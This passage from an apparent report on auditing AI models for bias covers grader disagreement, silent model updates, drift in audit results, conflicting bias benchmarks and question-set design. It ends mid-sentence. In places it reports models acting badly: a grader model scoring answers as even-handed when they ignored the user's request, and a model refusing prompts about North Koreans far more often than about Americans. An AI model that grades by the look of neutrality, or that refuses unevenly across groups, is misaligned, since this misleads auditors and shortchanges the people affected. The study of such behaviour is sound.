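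Two graders may also interpret the same instructions differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts from the company's even-handedness test. The graders disagreed most about Llama 4, which had by far the lowest score. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

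Irrelevant details, such as a claim that most people prefer one answer, can also sway a grader. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, had a second model read the first one's reasoning before giving the final judgement. The best single checker raised the overall score only from 0.805 to 0.824. A model that resisted these influences well wasn't necessarily good at catching them in another model's reasoning, so an auditor has to test the two models together. Their tests also used factual questions, so the results may not apply to political speeches, which have no answer key.

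People therefore still need to check some of the answers. Usually, a person reviews the grader's score and corrects it if necessary. University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* criticises this arrangement, and Dietz warns in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that it can lead experts to rubber-stamp the score. Dietz proposes that people decide what information matters and that a model then looks for it in each answer. For speeches on immigration, a person could list the main arguments on each side, and the grader could mark which ones appear. If people do check individual scores, they should grade the answers before they see the grader's score.

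The hand-checked sample also has to be large enough to compare the grader's errors between groups. The Oversight Board's grader matched human reviewers on 97% of 390 answers. If half of those answers concerned restrictive countries, the check could have missed a difference of about 3 points between the grader's error rates for restrictive and other countries. A difference of that size could account for all of a 2-point gap in an audit's results, but only a small part of the Board's 20-point gap.

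In a name-swapping test, the auditor can hide the names from the grader, which removes the most obvious reason for its errors to differ by group. A person can also read every pair in which the grader graded the two responses differently. At GPT-3.5-turbo's rate, a test of 1,130 pairs would produce only about 66 such pairs. Checking them catches false differences, and checking a random sample of the other pairs gives an estimate of how many real differences the grader missed.

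### Can outsiders tell when a model changes?

A silent update is a change to a served model that the provider doesn't announce. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documents and APIs of nine model providers to see what an outsider could learn about such changes. The table shows some results from this August study.

| What the provider offers | Providers, out of nine |
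|---|---|
| Dated or numbered model names in the API | 9 |
| Documentation of names that stay fixed to one version | 5 |
| A central list of which version each general name points to | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact version tested | 1 |
| A way to confirm that the served model is the one in the safety report | 0 |
| Terms of service that don't restrict benchmarking | 3 |

OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking" but doesn't specify which dated version, such as the API's gpt-5-2025-08-07, produced them. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Auditors know even less about chat products, because none of the seven providers that Abraham and Bucknall could assess disclosed which dated version the public was using.

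The finding that six providers restrict benchmarking depends on a broad reading of their terms. Cohere bans it explicitly. The other five restrict using their services to develop or support competing products, and it's unclear whether that would cover an independent bias audit. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest.

The study measures what companies disclose, so it can't show how often silent updates happen or whether they affect bias. One person did the scoring, though a co-author then checked the evidence. The study also shows that better disclosure is possible. Replicate, which hosts models, identifies each version by a code computed from its contents, so an auditor can confirm later that the version hasn't changed.

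### How much does bias change in a year?

Facchini repeated the same audit over 13 months. Models read a startup pitch and a short profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The profiles differed only in the founder's name, pronouns and university. The audit mainly compared founders from elite universities (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) with founders from less prestigious ones in the same countries. Each run had 5,400 prompts.

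Facchini distinguishes two ways an audit can go out of date. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model behind a name but changes how the model is served. Anthropic did this openly on July 1, 2026, when it redeployed Claude Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. Since October 8, 2026, for example, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

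The table shows how much more the models invested in founders from elite universities, in standard deviations of the amounts. Arrows mark a change of model.

| Model | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, fixed version | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 → V4 Pro | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
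| Mistral Large 2411 → 2512 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → 3.7 Flash → 3.8 Flash | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.61 |

GPT-4.1 is the best test of version drift, because Facchini requested the same dated version with identical prompts. Taken together, the nine effects of university and name changed significantly over the year (p = 0.005), but no single effect changed significantly once Facchini accounted for the small number of names and the nine tests. The model probably changed in some way, but the evidence that its preference for elite universities shrank is weak. An auditor also can't tell from outputs whether OpenAI replaced the model or served the same model differently.

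Claude Fable 5.1's results rose significantly in five weeks, even after correction, while the API kept returning the same model name. But Facchini repeated each test only once, so nobody knows how much Claude's results normally vary between runs. Three of the five models tested twice under the same name in autumn 2026 showed no significant change.

An audit is even less informative about a model's successor. DeepSeek V3.1 funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and DeepSeek V4 Pro funded them 33 points more often. Among funded founders, however, the advantage of those from elite universities fell from about €30,400 to €9,400, so an auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported a large improvement. Political slant can also differ between models from one company. The LessWrong post *does chatgpt really have a strong left wing bias*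 notes that on Tracking AI, a regularly updated political quiz, GPT-5.6 scored furthest left of all the models while GPT-4o was among the most moderate.

The direction of the bias lasted much longer than its size. All sixteen runs favoured founders from elite universities and favoured women. Facchini concludes that a whole class of models shares such biases, although each audit result applies only to one model on one date. The university results fit this conclusion well, but Facchini chose that preference because it was large and likely to appear in every model, and a founder's degree may be a legitimate consideration for an investor. Facchini also gave the theory its current form only after collecting the September 2025 and September 2026 data, so those results don't test it independently. The difference between GPT-3.5-turbo and later models in Gao and colleagues' audit suggests that small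 racial gaps may be less stable.

### When to repeat an audit

New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit for a year. Facchini found no notice period that long in providers' documents, and no standard contract that promised a stable model. OpenAI's policy is to give six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but it gave three for GPT-4.1, which it plans to shut down on January 14, 2027. Mistral also gave three months instead of six for Mistral Large 2411.

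Facchini therefore recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes, instead of at fixed intervals. Abraham and Bucknall suggest three triggers for new disclosures or tests: a change in what the model can do, a measurable drift in its behaviour, and a change to another part of the system, such as its instructions or filters. Outsiders can act on such triggers only if they hear about the change, and Claude's shift came without any announcement that Facchini could find. An auditor needs both kinds of re-audit:

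- Repeat the full audit before relying on a new model, including one that the provider has put behind an old name.
- Repeat it after any announced change to the filters, instructions or default settings.
- When a provider announces that it will retire a model, audit the replacement before switching.
- In between, run a smaller check on a schedule. For a system that makes decisions about people, once a month is reasonable, given that Claude's results changed within five weeks.

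Detecting a change takes more data than detecting a gap, because both measurements have errors. If the two audits use separate sets of pairs and the gaps are small, each audit needs about

n = 7.84 × 2d / (change in the gap)².

With d at 0.058, detecting a 2-point change requires about 2,270 pairs in each audit, which take just under an hour to run at 82 prompts a minute. Detecting a 1-point change requires about 9,100 pairs. Using the same pairs in both audits may reduce these numbers, because differences between the applications then partly cancel out.

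It also helps to run the first audit twice, a few days apart, to learn how much the result varies when the provider has announced no change. Even if the model never changes, twelve independent monthly checks at the 5% level have about a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so an auditor who sees a change should run the test again before reporting it.

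## Do different audits agree on which model is more biased?

An audit's ranking can help an employer choose the less biased of two models only if other reasonable audits would give a similar ranking. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, tested this in September by running ten instruments (question sets together with their answer formats and scoring rules) on the same ten models. Several of the instruments clearly detected gender bias, but they differed on which models had the most.

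### Ten instruments on ten models

Guey and colleagues rebuilt the ten instruments from their published designs, with 12 to 40 questions each and 268 in total. All the questions were about gender stereotypes in 40 occupations. The team reached every model through a single service that passes requests on to different providers, and sent each question three times at temperature zero. Four of the instruments show how different the tasks were:

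- Marked Personas has the model write descriptions of imaginary people, which the auditor scores for stereotypes.
- WinoBias has the model decide whom a pronoun refers to, as in "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was running late."
- BiasLab has the model agree or disagree with mirrored statements, such as one that favours men for a job and one that favours women.
- The Hiring probe makes the model choose between two equally good candidates, with no neutral option.

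Guey and colleagues put the results on a common scale. A positive score means the answers favour men or fit the stereotype, and a negative score means they favour women. The table shows seven of the ten models.

| Model | Marked Personas | WinoBias | BiasLab | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +0.16 | +0.11 | −0.32 | −0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.65 | 0.00 | −0.51 | Refused |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.68 | +0.33 | −0.17 | −0.48 |
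| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.55 | +0.45 | −0.33 | −0.35 |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.56 | +0.18 | −0.39 | −0.83 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +0.63 | +0.35 | −0.37 | +0.06 |
| Mistral Large | +0.75 | +0.83 | −0.55 | 0.00 |
| Average of all models scored | +0.57 | +0.27 | −0.38 | −0.37 |

Mistral Large had the largest bias of all ten models on the first three instruments and no measured bias on the fourth, Hiring. A buyer who saw only the Hiring result would pick it, but would probably avoid it if they saw any of the other three instead.

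Guey and colleagues report that eight of the ten instruments detected bias, but their test detects bias too easily. They dropped the plus or minus sign from each model's score before averaging, so random errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out. For example, Discrim-Eval, which asks for yes-or-no decisions about people, averages 0.04 by this method but 0.00 with the signs kept. The evidence is much better for the four instruments in the table and for OpinionQA, a survey of opinions about work. When they repeatedly resampled the questions, each of these five instruments showed bias in the same direction at least 95% of the time.

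### Measuring agreement between rankings

To measure how well the rankings agreed, Guey and colleagues used a statistic called Kendall's W. Each instrument ranks the models, and the auditor adds up the ranks that each model received. If the instruments agree, some models collect mostly low ranks and others mostly high ones, so the totals are far apart. If they disagree, the totals are similar. With m instruments and n models,

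W = 12S / (m² × (n³ − n)),

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. W is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when all the totals are equal. Suppose three instruments rank three models identically. The totals are 3, 6 and 9, so S is 18 and W is 12 × 18 / (9 × 24) = 1. If each model instead comes first once, second once and third once, every total is 6 and W is 0.

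The main comparison covered eight instruments and nine models. It left out two instruments that barely distinguished the models, and Claude Sonnet 4, which refused the Hiring probe. Agreement between the instruments' rankings (W) was 0.07. Random rankings would give 0.12 on average and would reach at least 0.07 about 83% of the time (p = 0.83). Leaving out BiasLab, the team's own instrument, raised W only to 0.08.

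This result rules out strong agreement but not weak agreement. W had to be above 0.23 to be statistically significant, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.12 between pairs of rankings. If the true average were 0.1, a test of this size would probably not detect it.

The ranking also depends on what counts as more biased. Guey and colleagues ranked models by the size of their bias, whichever group it favoured. Calculated from their published scores, the correlation between the WinoBias and Hiring rankings is about −0.6 under that method, but about +0.5 when models are ranked from most favourable to men to most favourable to women. Qwen3 had the strongest preference for women in hiring and a fairly weak male stereotype with pronouns. Someone who worries only about discrimination against women would therefore see more agreement between these two instruments than someone who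 objects to any preference. Across all eight instruments, ranking by direction raised W to 0.21, still not significant (p = 0.09).

Guey and colleagues repeated the comparison for social class and age. For class, the rankings again agreed no more than expected by chance (W = 0.10, p = 0.82). For age, they agreed significantly (W = 0.32, p = 0.012), but only seven models had scores on every instrument. The agreement was no longer significant when the team left out either the two instruments that barely distinguished the models on gender (p = 0.054) or the two that barely distinguished them on age (p = 0.14). Using fewer instruments also leaves less data, so these results don't prove that the agreement was due to chance, but it is too fragile to support a ranking.

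### Noisy instruments or different kinds of bias?

Noise alone can make instruments disagree. An instrument is reliable to the extent that it would give models the same scores on a fresh sample of questions. To estimate reliability, an auditor can split the questions into two halves, score every model on each half, correlate the two sets of scores, and correct for each half being shorter than the full test. Among the instruments in the main comparison, only WinoBias (0.57) and Hiring (0.56) were moderately reliable. BiasLab's reliability was 0.11, and several instruments had negative values, which means they had no usable reliability.

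Reliability might be low because the leading models are so similar. A test that is too imprecise to rank models with nearly equal bias could still detect a model whose bias is very different. Guey and colleagues therefore added six older or smaller models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.2 3B. If similarity were the only problem, the wider range of models should have improved both reliability and agreement.

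Reliability improved for some instruments, rising from 0.39 to 0.71 for Marked Personas and from 0.11 to 0.22 for BiasLab. Agreement didn't improve. W was 0.13 for all sixteen models and 0.11 for the six weaker ones, and neither value was significant. Guey and colleagues conclude that the instruments probably measure different things, though they don't claim to have proved it.

This experiment supports their conclusion less strongly than it seems to. They didn't run their two most reliable instruments, WinoBias and Hiring, on the weaker models, and most of the others were still noisy. Even if two instruments measure exactly the same thing, noise limits the expected correlation between their scores to the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For BiasLab (reliability 0.22) and OpinionQA (0.13), that is about 0.17. Noise alone could therefore explain why the rankings kept disagreeing.

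### Opposite directions

The direction of the bias is better evidence that the instruments measure different things. The models favoured women when they had to choose a candidate or respond to mirrored statements, but their free text and pronoun choices fitted male stereotypes. The Hiring average of −0.37 means they chose the woman about two-thirds of the time. Noise is very unlikely to produce such consistent leanings in opposite directions.

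The contrast was even greater for social class. In the Hiring probe, models chose the working-class candidate over the elite one in 273 of 278 decisions, although the personas they wrote mildly fitted class stereotypes. Age was an exception, because models favoured younger candidates in the Hiring probe but leaned the other way in BiasLab.

Discrim-Eval also tests decisions and found no overall lean, so the split isn't simply between decisions and text. It presents one person at a time, whereas a forced choice can turn a tiny preference into a decision, as Rozado's hiring audit showed. The Hiring probe has only 12 questions, which Guey and colleagues wrote for their study, so the result should be repeated with a larger, independent set.

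Averaging scores across the instruments doesn't solve the problem, because opposite biases cancel out. GPT-5.2's scores on the eight instruments average about −0.05, although it strongly favoured women in hiring. Guey and colleagues use such averages to compare American and Chinese models. The averages are nearly equal, at +0.03 and +0.02, but this is weak evidence that the two groups have similar biases.

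A much larger comparison also suggests that the choice of benchmark matters more than the demographic group being tested. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models. Gender and race scores from the same benchmark ranked the models much more similarly than gender scores from two different benchmarks did, with an average correlation 0.72 higher. If the benchmarks measured gender bias itself, gender scores from different benchmarks should have ranked the models similarly.

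Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ, the question-answering test of stereotypes, correlates more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. On the question about who is bad with computers, a model might choose the 60-year-old because of a stereotype, or because it failed to detect that the text gives no answer. Both mistakes count the same in the accuracy score, so a model that reasons better may look less biased.

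A model's caution can also affect its ranking. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, compared three methods on five older models. For nationality bias, Llama-3.1-8B came last on BBQ but second when a grader model scored its answers to loaded questions. It tended to reply "not answerable" even when BBQ's text identified the person, which BBQ counts as an error. The example shows how caution can lower a model's score on one test and raise it on another, but five models are too few for a general conclusion.

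### When every model gives the same answer

Guey and colleagues left two instruments, BBQ and BiasAsker, out of their main ranking. BiasAsker prompts the model to compare two groups directly, and in 98% of its answers, the median model said they were equal. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, nearly all the models replied that the text didn't contain the answer. A test is saturated when nearly all models give the same neutral answer, because it can no longer distinguish between them.

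*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) distinguishes saturation from stagnation. In both cases, the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable, but on a saturated benchmark they are also close to the ceiling. By that definition, BiasLab has stagnated but not saturated. The models' scores are too similar for its 32 questions to rank them reliably, but they are still far from neutral.

Saturation depends on the models and the topic. Differences between models accounted for 0.5% of the variation in BBQ scores among the ten leading models, and 10.8% when the six weaker ones were included. On age, BBQ scores varied more between models than scores on almost any other instrument. Gemini 3 Flash was also an exception on BiasAsker, answering "equal" only 45% of the time.

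A near-perfect score on a saturated test still shows that a model avoids the obvious stereotypes the test covers. It can't show that one leading model is less biased than another, and it provides little evidence about other tasks. Yet BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark result reported at launch for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Desai and colleagues' survey of recent releases.

### Refusals need their own column

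Claude Sonnet 4 refused every gender question in the Hiring probe, saying it couldn't decide from names alone. Guey and colleagues consider this arguably the right response, but it left the model without a score. Counting the refusals as zero bias would have tied Claude with Mistral Large, which did answer and chose men and women equally often.

Claude never picked a candidate on the age questions, but it refused only 8% of the questions about class. GPT-5.2 also declined to choose by age. Guey and colleagues recommend reporting "declined" as a separate outcome alongside the bias score so that readers can see such differences.

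Refusals can also show bias that an audit should detect. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small open-weight models about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. On prompts that asked for a decision, such as whether to help someone with housing, Llama 3.1 8B refused 58 of the 60 about North Koreans and 33 of the 60 about Americans, a gap of 42 percentage points. The other two models refused none. Many audits discard refusals before scoring, which would remove this gap from their results.

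Keeping the refusals didn't reveal the gap in refusal rates between groups either. Kashif and colleagues passed them to seven scoring tools, including four grader models, and none detected it. The tools score one answer at a time, and a polite refusal rarely looks biased by itself. One grader flagged answers about North Koreans as biased 6.2 times as often as answers about Americans. Including the refusals lowered the ratio to 4.9, which made the model's treatment of North Koreans look better even though it refused prompts about them more often. An auditor has to compare refusal rates across groups to find the gap.

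Audits can also miscount refusals. A filter that searched only for a straight apostrophe in "can't" missed twenty of Llama's refusals, which used a curly one. With that filter, the refusal rate for North Koreans was 1.15 times the rate for Americans, instead of 1.76 times.

This gap comes from one small model, so its size is weak evidence about current commercial models. Prompts about North Korea may also trigger refusals because of sanctions. Raw refusal rates can mislead when prompts about some groups are more hostile than prompts about others. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) adjusted for this difference and found gaps of up to about 2 percentage points. Paired prompts avoid the problem because the requests are the same for every group.

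A higher refusal rate can also protect a group. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) found that models refused harmful requests about Jews and Muslims more often than similar requests about Christians, which left Christians less protected.

### How many questions would a reliable ranking need?

More questions make a test more reliable because the quirks of individual questions average out. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how many times longer a test has to be:

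k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R)),

where r is the current reliability, R is the target and k is the multiple. A common target is 0.8. The Hiring probe has 12 questions and a reliability of 0.557, so

k = 0.8 × 0.443 / (0.557 × 0.2) ≈ 3.18,

and the probe needs about 3.18 × 12 ≈ 38 questions. BiasLab has 32 questions and a reliability of 0.113, so

k = 0.8 × 0.887 / (0.113 × 0.2) ≈ 31.4,

which means about 1,000 questions. Marked Personas would need about 248 instead of 40.

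These numbers are rough because the reliabilities are very uncertain. The plausible range for the Hiring probe's reliability is −0.54 to +0.97. If its true reliability were 0.2, the probe would need 192 questions instead of 38. The formula also assumes that the new questions are as good as the old ones and that the models differ as much as those in the original test, since more similar models require a longer test.

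When a grader model scores the answers, adding questions may never make the results reliable enough, because the grader's own quirks don't average out. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimated the best reliability a single grader could reach on four sets of open-ended questions, however many questions the auditor added. The limits ranged from 0.60 to 0.79, all below the usual target. These weren't bias tests, but the same problem could affect any audit that relies on one grader. The Hiring probe avoids this problem because a program can read the choice directly.

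A longer test also can't make different instruments agree. With 1,000 questions, BiasLab might rank models reliably by how they respond to mirrored statements, but a model that scores well could still write stereotyped personas. Guey and colleagues rebuilt all ten instruments and haven't yet checked them against the originals, so the question counts apply only to the rebuilt versions.

### Comparing models with one another

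An auditor can find out what changed between two releases without ranking them. *Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2026, ICLR) proposes measuring how similar two models' biases are instead of scoring each model alone. The paper compares 30 models from four families on more than a million prompts. Five of its six measures use only the models' answers, and the sixth compares internal activations, which requires the weights.

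The measures help explain why a score improved. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, a model can look less biased because it says "unknown" more often or because its remaining answers are more balanced. The usual bias score combines these effects by multiplying the lean of the model's definite answers by the share of questions it doesn't answer with "unknown". If the lean is +20 in two releases of a model but the share of "unknown" answers rises from 50% to 90%, the score falls from +10 to +2, although the definite answers are as stereotyped as before.

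Jeong and colleagues therefore also calculate an unknown-flip rate:

flip rate = biased answers that became "unknown" / all biased answers from the earlier version.

The preprint uses the flip rate to compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version, but the measure works for any two releases. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B gave biased answers to 651 ambiguous questions about gender, and the tuned version answered "unknown" to 425 of them, a flip rate of 65%. The preprint's table gives 15% because it divides by all 2,836 questions, including those the base model had already answered with "unknown". Auditors who adopt the measure should follow its definition and divide only by the number of biased answers from the base model.

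Answering "unknown" more often doesn't always lower a model's bias score. Tuning cut the average score on ambiguous questions from +18.6 to +1.4 for Llama 3.1 8B but raised it from +12.0 to +15.7 for the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, even though the tuned 3B model replaced many biased answers with "unknown".

Jeong and colleagues also used UnQover, a set of ambiguous questions whose only answer choices are two people. GPT-4o mini often answered "unknown" on BBQ but leaned towards women on UnQover. Auditors who track releases should therefore run both kinds of question, because a new release could improve on one and get worse on the other.

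Similarity between two models doesn't show that either is unbiased, because both can be equally biased. One similarity measure also compares only how often each model gives each answer, so two releases that both chose men 50 times and women 50 times would look identical even if they disagreed on every question. Comparing the answers question by question avoids this second problem.

A close match between two models is weak evidence that one is a copy of the other. Jeong and colleagues suggest that a suspiciously close match could reveal copying, but in their data, Meta's tuned Llama 3 70B was almost indistinguishable from some of Google's tuned Gemma models on one measure.

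## How should a question set be built so that results can be compared?

Guey and colleagues' ten instruments had different tasks, answer formats and scoring rules, so a difference between two results could come from any of these. Results can be compared when only one thing changes at a time, such as the context, model, date or language.

Anthropic's *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin et al., 2023) set the pattern for building comparable question sets. Tamkin and colleagues had a language model write 96 scenarios that each required a decision about a person, such as whether to grant a loan, and kept 70. They put every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races into each scenario, which made 9,450 prompts. "Yes" was always the favourable answer. Because all the scenarios used the same groups and answer format, one statistical model could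 estimate the gaps between groups in all 70.

The set also had limits. Each scenario described a single case, so the audit couldn't show whether an applicant's group mattered more for borderline applicants than for strong ones. The audit also used only one answer format, and it measured the probability of "yes", which many APIs don't return.

### A design for hiring, lending and triage

An auditor can keep that structure and remove those limits. Suppose the question set has to cover job applications, loan applications and emergency patients, the three contexts in *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026). The auditor first writes down what would count as harm. The decisions and ratings in this table follow that paper's design.

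| Context | Harm | Decision | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | A suitable applicant loses an interview | Advance the applicant? | Quality, 0 to 100 |
| Lending | A reliable borrower gets no loan, or a dearer one | Approve the loan? | Interest tier, 1 to 5 |
| Triage | An urgent patient waits too long | Escalate the case? | Urgency, 1 to 5 |

Equal treatment isn't always the right standard. Abdominal pain can mean something different in a woman who might be pregnant, so a model that ignores the patient's sex may make a medical error. A clinician should therefore confirm that each triage case calls for the same urgency whoever the patient is.

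The correct answer to some questions is a matter of opinion. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark in which half the questions call for treating groups differently. One asks which group's share of college teachers we should try to increase, Black or White Americans. The benchmark's answer is Black Americans, because they are underrepresented. Plenty of people would disagree, so auditors should publish the standard they use to judge answers along with their results.

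The auditor next writes the base cases, which contain no clue to anyone's race or sex. Each context might have 30 situations, each written at four levels of quality, for a total of 120 cases: clearly strong, just good enough, not quite good enough, and clearly weak. The two middle levels matter most for yes-or-no decisions, because a slight preference can't change the answer to a clear case.

Roy, Majumdar and Deb built levels like these for 14 jobs in India in *Can AI Judge You?* (2026). They started with a résumé that met every requirement, then removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones, which gave 15 versions per job. When they removed three requirements from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time. A yes-or-no test with that résumé could easily show no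 gap between names even if changing the name changed the score by several points.

The clearly weak cases are also useful because a biased model might promote unqualified people from a favoured group, which an audit using only good applicants would miss.

A set with many borderline cases will exaggerate the overall gap if such cases are rarer in real life. If a model has a gap of 4 points on borderline cases and none on the others, a set that is half borderline will show an overall gap of 2 points. If only 10% of real applicants are borderline, the real gap is 0.4 points. The auditor should report the gap at each level, so that an employer can weight the levels to match its own applicants.

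A language model can write the cases, but it might make a résumé better or worse while adding the group signal. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026), Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, mostly staff of the recruitment firm ManpowerGroup, therefore write neutral résumés first and add the signal in a second step. They also recommend using one family of models to write the résumés and another to score them, since a model may prefer its own style. If the signal is only a name, a simple program can insert it and confirm that nothing else changed.

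The auditor then pairs every case with every name. With four races, two sexes and five names for each combination, each case has 40 versions. Vohra and Ravikiran used this full crossing in their main test. It prevents the scheduling error that nearly misled them in a smaller test.

The set needs at least two answer formats, so separate prompts here ask for the decision and for the rating. If employers will use the model to compare candidates, the auditor should add rankings and allow ties. *Beyond the Name* (2026) gave nine models pairs of résumés. When the models had to choose one, one group's selection rate was as low as 0.39 times another's, which would look like severe discrimination. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models called at least 94% of pairs a tie, and the disparity disappeared.

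### Order, controls and planted gaps

When models rank candidates, the auditor has to rotate the order in which the candidates appear. A fixed correction won't work, because models differ in which position they favour. The models in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit slightly favoured the first candidate, but all four models in Roy and colleagues' study picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second.

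Four candidates can be ordered in 24 ways, but four prompts are enough to balance race, quality and position. In this example, 1 is the strongest application and 4 is the weakest.

| Prompt | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | White, 1 | Black, 2 | Hispanic, 3 | Asian, 4 |
| B | Black, 3 | White, 4 | Asian, 1 | Hispanic, 2 |
| C | Hispanic, 4 | Asian, 3 | White, 2 | Black, 1 |
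| D | Asian, 2 | Hispanic, 1 | Black, 4 | White, 3 |

Vohra and Ravikiran used a Graeco-Latin square for their disguised rankings. Each race appears once in each position and once at each level of quality, so a model that ranks only by quality, or only by position, will give all four races the same average rank.

The order of answer options can also affect a model's answers. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) recommends asking each question with the options in both orders and averaging the results. But a model can be biased even if the order doesn't affect it, as gpt-oss-20B was on all three benchmarks in that audit.

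The auditor repeats some prompts unchanged and varies an irrelevant detail, such as a hobby, in others to see how much the answers change for reasons unrelated to race or sex. If changing the hobby shifts the ratings as much as changing the name does, the difference between names isn't evidence of demographic bias.

The auditor should also plant gaps of known size, preferably in the raw answers, where they test the scoring as well as the statistics. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) describes mistakes that produce no error message, such as reading a public dataset's labels backwards. When Kumar put two labelling mistakes back into the analysis, real differences between languages seemed to disappear. A planted gap would have exposed the mistakes by showing up with the wrong sign or not at all.

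Without the rankings and controls, the design needs 3 × 120 × 40 × 2 = 28,800 prompts. At the earlier rate of 82 prompts a minute, running them takes about six hours. At the earlier example prices, it costs about $46 for one-word answers and about $760 if the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning for each prompt.

This design gives 1,200 pairs of yes-or-no answers for comparing two races in one context. The smallest gap it can detect between the races is about 2 percentage points if the two answers differ in 6% of pairs, and about 3 points if they differ in 15%. The true minimum will be somewhat higher because ten pairs share each case and so are not fully independent.

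### Why raw gaps don't compare across contexts

Suppose a model approves 56% of White-named applicants and 54% of Black-named ones in one context, and 6% and 4% in another. The gap is 2 percentage points in both contexts, but the other common measures differ a lot between them.

| Measure | 56% and 54% | 6% and 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | +2 points | +2 points |
| Impact ratio | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Odds ratio | 1.08 | 1.53 |
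| Extra rejections per 1,000 Black-named applicants | 20 | 20 |

The odds ratio divides one group's odds of a "yes" (its "yes" rate over its "no" rate) by the other's:

(0.56 / 0.44) / (0.54 / 0.46) ≈ 1.08

(0.06 / 0.94) / (0.04 / 0.96) ≈ 1.53

Unlike the impact ratio, the odds ratio is equally far from 1 whether the auditor counts approvals or rejections. It also accounts for how little room a rate near 0% or 100% has to move. The same slight preference, an odds ratio of 1.08, would produce a gap of 2 points where 56% of White-named applicants pass and only about 0.4 points where 6% do. Tamkin and colleagues measured gaps in log odds for this reason.

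An auditor should report both odds ratios and point gaps. Odds ratios are better for comparing the strength of a model's preference in lending and in hiring, while point gaps show how many people the preference affects.

Ratings have a similar problem, because models use the same scale differently. Roy and colleagues compared each model's scores with its yes-or-no decisions to find the score that best separated shortlisted candidates from rejected ones. The cutoff was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so a score of 60 meant being shortlisted by the first model but rejected by the second.

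One remedy is to express the gap in units of qualifications. Removing three requirements lowered MiniMax-M3's score for the software engineer by 12.5 points, or about 4 points each. A gap of 0.5 points between names would then equal about an eighth of the effect of a missing requirement. This works only if the model responds sensibly to qualifications, and a missing requirement may matter more in some jobs than in others.

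The number of groups also affects the result. Many audits report the difference between the best-treated and worst-treated groups, which tends to grow as the auditor adds groups, even if the model treats them all alike. Morla and colleagues calculated that, with normally distributed noise, the average spread among six groups is 2.25 times the average difference between two. In an earlier draft, they had compared a six-group spread with the difference between two identical runs and mistaken the resulting ratio of about 2.4 for substantial bias. Unless the auditor corrects for this, an audit of six groups in the United States will tend to show a larger difference than an audit of two groups in India.

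### A regression that separates group from context

A regression can estimate all the gaps together. For yes-or-no decisions, a suitable one is

log odds of "yes" = baseline + context + group + (group × context) + case + name.

Take hiring and White names as the reference. The terms then have these meanings:

| Term | What it tells the auditor |
|---|---|
| Context | How much more or less often the model says "yes" to White names in lending or triage than in hiring |
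| Group | The gap in hiring |
| Group × context | How much the gap in lending or triage differs from the gap in hiring |
| Case | How strong this particular application is |
| Name | How this name does compared with others from the same group |

Suppose the group term for Black names is −0.08 and the group × context term for lending is −0.35. In hiring, White-named applicants have e^0.08 ≈ 1.08 times the odds of a "yes". In lending, the two terms add up to −0.43, so the odds ratio is e^0.43 ≈ 1.5.

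To claim that the model is more biased in lending than in hiring, the auditor has to show that the difference between the two gaps, −0.35, is distinguishable from zero. A significant gap in lending and a nonsignificant one in hiring are not enough, because the two estimates may still be close together.

The case and name terms are varying intercepts, which treat the 360 cases (120 per context) and 40 names as samples from larger collections and estimate how much they vary. This keeps the effect of one unusual name, such as Greg Baker in Young and Matthews' pain audit, from being counted as an effect of race.

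It also shows when more prompts won't help. Suppose names within a group vary with a standard deviation of 0.10 in log odds. With ten names per race, this variation alone gives the gap between two races a standard error of

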